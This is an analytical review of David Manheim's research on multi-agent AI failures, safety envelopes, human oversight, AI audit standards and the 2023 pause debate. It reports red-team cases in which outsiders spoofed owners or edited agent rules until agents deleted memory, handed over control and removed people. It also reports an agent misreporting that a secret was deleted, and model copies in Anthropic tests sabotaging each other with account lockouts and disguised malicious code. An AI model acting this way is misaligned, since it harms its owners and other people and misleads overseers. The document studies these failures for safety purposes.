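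An opponent can exploit ordinary measurement noise. In one of Manheim's models, the victim sees only a noisy measurement of its goal, while the opponent can see how noisy each case is and steers the victim towards the noisiest ones. In the earlier example with normal distributions, tripling the variance of the error would halve the expected goal value of a case that scores 4, from 2 to 1.

### Whether the list is complete

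When Manheim first circulated the list in 2018, he wanted it to be exhaustive and free of overlaps but wasn't sure it was either. In the October 2018 paper, he describes the failure modes as "not exhaustive". In the published version, he calls the list "conceptually complete" but adds that failures involving more than two parties may need more specific classes. He also leaves out failures that don't directly involve optimising a metric, such as an AI system picking up a bias from its training data. He doesn't explain why he became more confident.

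Manheim's categories overlap, as he worried they might. He first classed an attacker who exploits a quirk in the victim's goal under goal co-option, then moved this case to adversarial optimisation. Tricking other traders into chasing a price is adversarial optimisation if the trades are real, but input spoofing if the orders are fake. A commenter on the companion post thought that input spoofing and goal co-option were both special cases of adversarial optimisation, and that adversarial optimisation was itself a special case of the principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests.

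Rauba and Cepenas (2026) argue that researchers should treat multi-agent AI systems as principal-agent problems, because economists have already defined several forms of scheming and worked out remedies. Manheim agrees that many, but not all, of his cases fit this description. In the threshold model, for instance, nobody acts on anyone else's behalf and everybody wants the same outcome.

Manheim later wrote that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This fits the threshold model well, where every agent suffers a change of regime and the modes explain only how the others caused it, but it doesn't fit every coordination failure. As the commenter pointed out, people would overfish even if they knew exactly what would happen. Each crew keeps the whole benefit of its extra catch but bears only part of the loss, so it can have an accurate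 model, pursue its actual goal and still end up worse off than if everyone had held back. This also counts against Manheim's claim that all five modes are due to agents failing to model each other fully.

He also says that the dynamics behind these failures "seem unavoidable", although he ends the published paper by calling the failures "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". His argument shows that agents will always have imperfect models of each other, but not that these imperfections will do them much harm. By 2019, for example, AI played two-player no-limit poker better than any human, even though the game was far from fully solved.

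### Failures among AI agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked for failures in AI agents with access to real software. Manheim is one of the 38 authors. In February 2026, they gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them, which produced eleven case studies of failures. Several of these match Manheim's modes:

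- An outsider posed as an agent's owner and got it to delete its stored memory and hand over administrative control. This began as input spoofing and ended as goal co-option.
- An agent adopted a set of rules that an outsider could still edit. The outsider added new instructions, and the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It refused about half the time, until the outsider reworded the instructions. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked. This is close to goal co-option.
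- An agent named researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them rejected every remedy it offered as inadequate, until it agreed to leave the server. This is adversarial optimisation, because the researcher exploited the agent's tendency to make amends.
- Two agents exchanged messages for about an hour after a researcher told each to reply to the other. Shapira and colleagues cite Manheim's work on accidental steering here, but the match is loose, because the researcher was trying to create a loop.

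Other cases are harder to classify. One agent disabled its own email program to protect an outsider's secret and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the owner's online mailbox. Another mistook its own posts in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself. None of the eleven is a clear coordination failure. The agents' owners also suffered most of the harm, so these cases meet Manheim's definition only if serving the owner counts as the agent's goal.

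The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to spread malicious instructions to other agents, even when a researcher hid them in code or in an image. Another warned a fellow agent about a researcher's suspicious requests, and that agent said it would stop complying. But the team found no record of the decision in that agent's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

The study shows that such failures can happen, which was its aim, but not how often. Researchers chose their own attacks, sometimes adjusted them until they worked, and didn't record every failed attempt. The study had no comparison group of agents working alone, so it cannot show that interaction between agents made failures more likely. In most cases the attacker was a human, and the failure could have happened with a single AI agent. The study also cannot show whether Kimi or Claude was safer, because the two groups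 of agents had different owners and faced different attacks. The team had also ignored the software's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message the agents, so a more careful setup might have prevented some of the failures.

Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the task of rewriting one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents tended to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and planted disguised malicious code. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

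This counts against Manheim's prediction that such problems will inevitably worsen as AI systems become more complex. The evidence is limited, because in some of the Mythos 5 episodes one agent locked the others out before they agreed to a truce, and a more capable agent can lock others out faster. In the 2018 version of his paper, Manheim wrote that complex agents were more likely to have reward functions that others could exploit, but in the published version he wrote that simple agents were.

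Another Anthropic experiment produced something closer to a coordination failure. Agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic thinks copies of the same model are especially prone to such failures because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In the threshold example, that tendency would make all five agents more likely to move from 2 to 3 together.

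### Limiting what agents can do

Several remedies for single-agent failures offer less protection when other agents are present. For example, an agent can choose at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one. Manheim thinks this makes the agent less likely to push a system too far or exploit others, but doesn't stop others from exploiting it. Isolating an agent completely would protect it, if the isolation held, but would also stop it from interacting with anyone. He also suggests redesigning financial markets and building agents that fail gracefully when others exploit them.

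Manheim wants this work done before unsafe systems are widely deployed, because stopping the failures afterwards may be impossible without recalling the systems. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter agreed that slowing deployment seemed sensible but worried that some failures would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The reviewer suggested deploying AI quickly in areas such as local parking and very slowly in critical infrastructure. A second reviewer pointed out that the paper doesn't argue that these failures affect existential risk.

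In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (2018), Manheim looks for a way to limit AI systems that act too fast for a person to approve each decision. A safety envelope is a set of limits within which a system may act freely. The best kind comes with a mathematical proof. For example, under one set of rules for self-driving cars, no cars will collide if they all follow every rule. Among other things, each car must stay far enough back to stop safely even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake equally hard, and the one behind takes a second to react, it needs a gap of at least 30 metres. The example shows that some multi-agent failures can be avoided, but it depends on knowing the physics of the system, and few systems are so well understood.

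Fixed limits are easier to set, such as the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to limit how far prices can move. Circuit breakers don't depend on any model of why prices move, so they can stop a crash that nobody foresaw. But they give much weaker assurance, and Manheim notes that traders still manipulate prices in markets that have them.

His proposal falls between these two. Automated monitoring, possibly with human help, would adjust the limits as conditions change. Suppose an AI system bans accounts that spread propaganda and keeps learning from new posts. An attacker could run obvious propaganda accounts and design their messages to teach the system to ban innocent people. Under Manheim's scheme, a separate program would watch for sudden changes in how such accounts behave. If it found one, the system could stop, or exclude the new data from its training, until someone had reviewed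 the change. The reviewer could take their time and check whether other sources showed the same change, which would suggest a wider trend instead of an attack. An industry body or a government regulator could set the limits so that the company running the system wouldn't have to.

Manheim calls this a stop-gap and knew of no such system when he wrote the paper. A patient attacker might change the accounts' behaviour too slowly for the monitor to detect, and one who only wanted to cause disruption could trigger the monitor on purpose. Whoever sets the limits also needs to know roughly where the danger begins. In the threshold example, a regulator who could see the total could stop the agents at 12, but only if they already knew about the threshold, because the results keep improving until the agents cross it.

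## Audits, human oversight and the regulation of AI

A safety envelope works only if somebody sets its limits and checks that they hold. Rules for AI often give this kind of job to a person. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that lawmakers and companies often invoke oversight without explaining how it would work, or whether it could. Aidan Homewood is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in London. Manheim presented the paper at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference.

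### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. Control means operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. (The word has a different meaning when control is contrasted with selection in optimisation.) Oversight means governance or after-the-fact review, which detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. For example, a cap on how much a trading program can spend is a control, and a monthly review of its trades is oversight.

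Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to a control. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system before release to find its faults, is a form of oversight, so it makes the system safer only if somebody then fixes the faults or restricts what the system can do. Similarly, an alarm for unusual behaviour achieves little unless somebody can stop the behaviour.

Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge each action in time. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for human supervision, but engineers understand it well enough to program all the limits. They can't do this if the setting keeps changing or the system can take almost any action. A person who approves each decision needs time, attention and expertise, and must be free to refuse. Companies sometimes include people only as a formality, in a process that leaves no room for their judgement.

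Oversight needs people who understand the system well enough to notice when it fails, which can be hard. For example, if predictive policing software sends officers to one district, they record more crime there, and the records then seem to confirm the prediction. It also helps if the people overseeing a system can undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

Whether a measure counts as control or oversight depends on what the system includes. Inspectors who reject faulty goods from an automated production line oversee that line, but they are also a control within the factory as a whole. Manheim and Homewood accept this and leave the classification to managers. That makes the distinction less useful for deciding what a law requires, because a company could relabel the same inspectors to suit the law's wording. Manheim and Homewood's demand that companies document what each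 measure does is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the label.

### An engineer who approves an AI agent's code

Manheim and Homewood give AI-written code as an example of something people cannot meaningfully oversee in real time. Developers can test code and sometimes prove that it has certain properties, but even the people building a complex system often don't know what a change will affect.

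They provide a form for documenting each method of supervision. Suppose an AI agent writes changes to a company's payment software and an engineer has to approve each one. The company might fill in the form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | An engineer approves or rejects each change before it goes live |
| Timing and type | During operation; human control |
| Risks addressed | Wrong payments and security holes |
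| Human involvement | One engineer reads every change and can reject it |
| Conditions for it to work | The engineer understands the affected code, has time to read the change and pays no penalty for rejecting it |
| Ways it can fail | The engineer gets tired or comes to trust the agent; a change does harm only in combination with others |
| Review plan | Every month, colleagues submit faulty changes and count how many the engineer catches |

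If the agent submits 200 changes in an eight-hour day, the engineer has less than two and a half minutes to review each, which doesn't meet the conditions for real supervision. A slower pace wouldn't help an engineer who cannot tell what a change affects. The company could restrict the agent to code that the engineer knows well, or release each change to a few customers first to limit any damage.

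Where a company has no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the engineer reviews every change, spots 20% of the harmful ones and stops 90% of those. The score is 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the engineer instead reviewed a random half of the changes more carefully and spotted 60% of the harmful ones among them, the score would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. The company might still prefer the worse arrangement, because it could then say that a human approves every change. The score doesn't account for how much harm each missed change does.

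Their maturity model grades a team's supervision as a whole:

1. The team hasn't defined its risks. Manheim and Homewood regard any controls it has as safety-washing, a false show of safety.
2. It publicises measures that miss key risks.
3. It matches risks to measures correctly and publicly, but doesn't monitor all the important risks.
4. It weighs trade-offs and publishes suitable measures, but only for some stages of development or without continuous monitoring.
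5. It covers all appropriate risks, publishes its measures before it even uses the system internally, and watches for new risks.

A company that argues only that an engineer approves each change would be at level 1 or 2. Manheim and Homewood accept that some systems, arguably including an AI text adventure game, don't need supervision, but they want developers to explain why the risk is small.

When Manheim announced the paper online in 2025, he said that meaningful oversight is absent where it is possible, and that in many cases it isn't possible. One reader took him to mean that AI companies let bad behaviour happen, wait for the public to notice and then try to stop it. Manheim replied that the problem was wider, and that in almost every use of AI nobody does enough, or at least nobody explains what they do. For the most advanced models, developers cannot list the possible failures clearly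 enough for a human observer to recognise one.

This claim is too sweeping for the evidence, because the paper reviews literature and doesn't survey companies. Some companies may supervise their systems well but keep the details private. Outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that do nothing, which is a good reason for audits.

### The case for an audit standards board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a standing body to write and update the rules by which auditors examine AI. A company that refused an outside audit because it had already checked its own accounts would look ridiculous, and they think AI developers deserve no more trust. Outside auditors also need rules that the developer didn't write. Auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but these agreements should be public so that readers know what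 the auditors cannot tell them.

Fixed rules go out of date quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and could read and generate images. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT turned models that only produced text into agents that pursued multi-step plans, and no internal audit had tested for this. A published test can also end up in a model's training data, and a good score then means little. Manheim and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company collects data, trains models and manages risk, as well as the finished product. They also want a board that can issue new guidance as problems appear.

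Manheim and colleagues also argue that publishing standards without such a board does harm, because standards pile up and contradict each other and nobody has the authority to retire the obsolete ones. As a result, no method becomes standard and companies ignore many of the standards. In their 2024 preprint, they called creating auditing standards "actively harmful", but in the published version they wrote that current approaches "can be" actively harmful.

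The softer wording fits the evidence better. Manheim and colleagues show that standards are growing in number and becoming outdated, but they give no example of an AI audit standard that left people less safe than having no standard would have. A new board could also simply add more standards unless regulators and companies agreed to follow it, and Manheim and colleagues concede that this agreement might not happen. They leave a coalition of companies, auditors and governments to decide the board's structure and funding, and whether it should accredit auditors.

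They are less clear about how much power the board should have. They say an audit should establish facts and leave the requirements to lawmakers. An insolvent company, for example, doesn't fail its financial audit if its accounts are accurate. But they also want standards groups to define tests that models must pass, with development or release halted if they fail. A board that set such tests would need much more legal authority than one that publishes guidance.

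Auditors should also report dangerous faults that the company fixes during the audit. A company that relies on auditors to find its faults has already failed to build a safe system, and fixing them quietly keeps other developers from learning about the problem.

Manheim and colleagues describe Microsoft's maturity model for responsible AI as a clear attempt to sidestep regulators. A few months later, Manheim and Homewood adapted five maturity levels from it. The criticism and the adaptation are compatible if outsiders do the grading, and Manheim and Homewood suggest that auditors and regulators use their version.

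### Lessons from accounting, aviation and nuclear power

Accounting supports the case for a standing body. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board routinely issues guidance on new accounting problems, and auditors examine confidential records without publishing them. But that board only writes the rules for companies' accounts. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets the rules for auditing listed American companies. Congress created it in 2002 after scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Enron had an outside auditor and established accounting standards, so apparently someone has to inspect the auditors too. AI auditing also differs from accounting because accountants can usually express an error in money, while AI auditors have no common unit for danger.

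Manheim and colleagues take from aviation the idea that auditors should examine a company's safety culture, for example by asking employees how they see its risks. Manheim made the broader case in a 2023 working paper, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, using the nuclear industry after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as his model. Investigators blamed the plant's culture as well as technical faults, and public pressure led to significant reforms. Manheim thinks the AI industry can borrow red-teaming, audits and methods for identifying risks early. The 2025 paper adds an example from crewed spaceflight, where managers gave lower-level staff more power to veto a decision if they noticed a problem.

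In *Safety culture for AI is important*, a summary of the working paper, Manheim lists several obstacles to a safety culture in AI. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on people outside the company, whereas a pilot shares the danger of a crash. Developers don't agree on what the risks are. Checklists and drills keep people alert to familiar dangers but don't suit most AI risks. AI companies have also inherited openness from academia and haste from start-ups, and they don't hire people who care about safety culture.

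Audits work best in companies that already care about safety, so relying on them to make companies safer is partly circular. A company that doesn't care may deceive the auditor or make the smallest fix it can. Manheim answers that an audit can at least make the lack of safety common knowledge.

A commenter on *Safety culture for AI is important* pointed out that the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters both came after Three Mile Island and were worse. Manheim replied with an article about the rise and fall of nuclear safety culture. Because the later disasters happened in the Soviet Union and Japan, they don't show that the American reforms after Three Mile Island failed, but they suggest that one country's lessons may not protect another. This matters for AI because the industry is so international.

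Boeing is a harder case for Manheim. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), its culture led to irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs even though aviation as a whole emphasised safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating culture as a component that a company can install, because culture determines which safety measures people regard as legitimate. This counts against certifying a company's culture with a survey. Auditors could learn more by asking whether a junior employee's objection has ever stopped a release.

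*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) groups Manheim's audit proposal with other work on domestic safety regulation and calls this work quite optimistic. It also notes that AI is less transparent than nuclear power and has less clearly defined safety goals.

### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois has made it urgent to settle who writes the audit rules. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first American law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI developers. From 2028, they must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing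 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. AI auditors don't yet have generally accepted standards like those in accounting. The 2028 deadline gives auditors and developers a reason to agree on some, but if they don't, they will have to choose among competing standards, which is the situation Manheim warned about.

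Developers must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring add that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit. Manheim wants auditors to report faults that the developer fixed during the audit, but such a summary could leave them out. The developer also chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer.

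In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), including Homewood, address several of these gaps. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting oversight board. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would have final approval of its standards. This settles where the board gets its authority and who deals with bad auditors, both of which Manheim left open. Brundage and colleagues also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

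Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The second, which requires more access and relies less on the company's word, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. An audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, and a major release would trigger a new review. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer could release several models between annual audits.

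ALTER suggests that Manheim's 2025 paper may have influenced a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a new institution. Its evidence is that language models estimated the probability at 40%. This is weak support, since the models presumably had no information about what Hassabis or his staff had read, and even a correct estimate of 40% would make influence less likely than not.

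### Work on standards and evaluations

Manheim also helps to write standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and attended a meeting of its AI committee in Singapore in April 2026. By mid-2026, a standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, had reached its final draft. It isn't binding, but ALTER expects governments, companies and courts to use such standards when judging whether an organisation did what it should have. ALTER wants it to be clear that a company cannot meet the standard just by naming a person who is notionally in the loop.

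ALTER has also contributed to two ISO technical specifications. In ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, it wanted the risks to include loss of control and bioterrorism. In ISO/IEC TS 25570, on reliability, it pressed for clarity about the limits of testing. Manheim has begun work on AI evaluation in another ISO group, but those projects were still at an early stage.

Manheim spent much of his time on Evals-Consensus.AI, a loose alliance that tries to establish what specialists in AI evaluation agree on. It used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The process had finished by mid-2026, and the team was writing up the results. He also contributed to a paper on Evaluation Cards, which accompanies a platform that compiles data on evaluations across models.

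This work is somewhat at odds with Manheim's argument against multiplying standards. ISO does have a standing committee that can revise what it publishes, but the committee meets only twice a year, and he says himself that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

### Whether to pause AI

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a debate on pausing AI. In his contribution, *What's in a Pause?* (16 September), Manheim wrote that he could not support any concrete proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent. He argued that nobody had clear criteria, enough support or a way to monitor compliance, and that a halt by one country or company would mainly help the least responsible developers.

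Manheim wanted an international agreement that could ban dangerous models, require approval for high-risk ones and let developers deploy the rest. Each ban would last until safety experts agreed to relax it. In the meantime, he wanted governments to track models larger than GPT-3 and enforce existing laws against the misuse of AI. He also called on every country to immediately pass a law that would ban training or deploying any model larger than GPT-4 without review by an international regulator, starting in 2025. Countries didn't pass such laws, and developers went on to build much more capable models without this review.

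Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* called this a "regulatory pause" and compared the proposed regulator to the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator would approve small models with little scrutiny and monitor new frontier models carefully.

Manheim had cited a specialised model that could help to design chemical weapons. A commenter objected that he had mixed up two kinds of AI, because a pause on large language models wouldn't have stopped that model. Manheim replied that governments need to track computing power in both cases. This only partly answers the objection, because a small specialised model may need too little computing power to attract attention.

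Nora Belrose made the strongest case against him in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She thought a global pause was unlikely, and that enforcing one would require global institutions powerful enough to raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

Manheim answered on 22 September that countries guard their sovereignty and can amend or abandon a treaty that has outlived its purpose. He compared the scheme to building permits, where a builder submits plans for approval and inspectors check the result. Enforcing it would mean monitoring the production of advanced chips and stopping a very small number of people from building what they want. He thought governments developing powerful AI themselves would be much more likely to produce a dictatorship.

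Manheim argues persuasively that a treaty need not last forever, but his claim that it would need little surveillance is less convincing. If researchers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, inspectors would have to watch many more people, which brings back Belrose's worry.

The debate changed some of Manheim's views. He had argued by analogy with nuclear weapons that a full moratorium was achievable, but now thought it would be harder. He also mostly accepted Matthew Barnett's claim, which he had previously doubted, that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He still supported a treaty, because negotiations take time and countries could step back if AI turned out to be safe.

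By 2025, Manheim was emphasizing audits more. He and his colleagues preferred independent boards to direct government regulation because boards can adapt faster. This may be consistent with his earlier view, since in 2023 he had already described industry standards and national rules as complements to a treaty. But he and Homewood doubt that control or oversight would work for many future autonomous systems, and they say society should decide whether to develop such systems at all.
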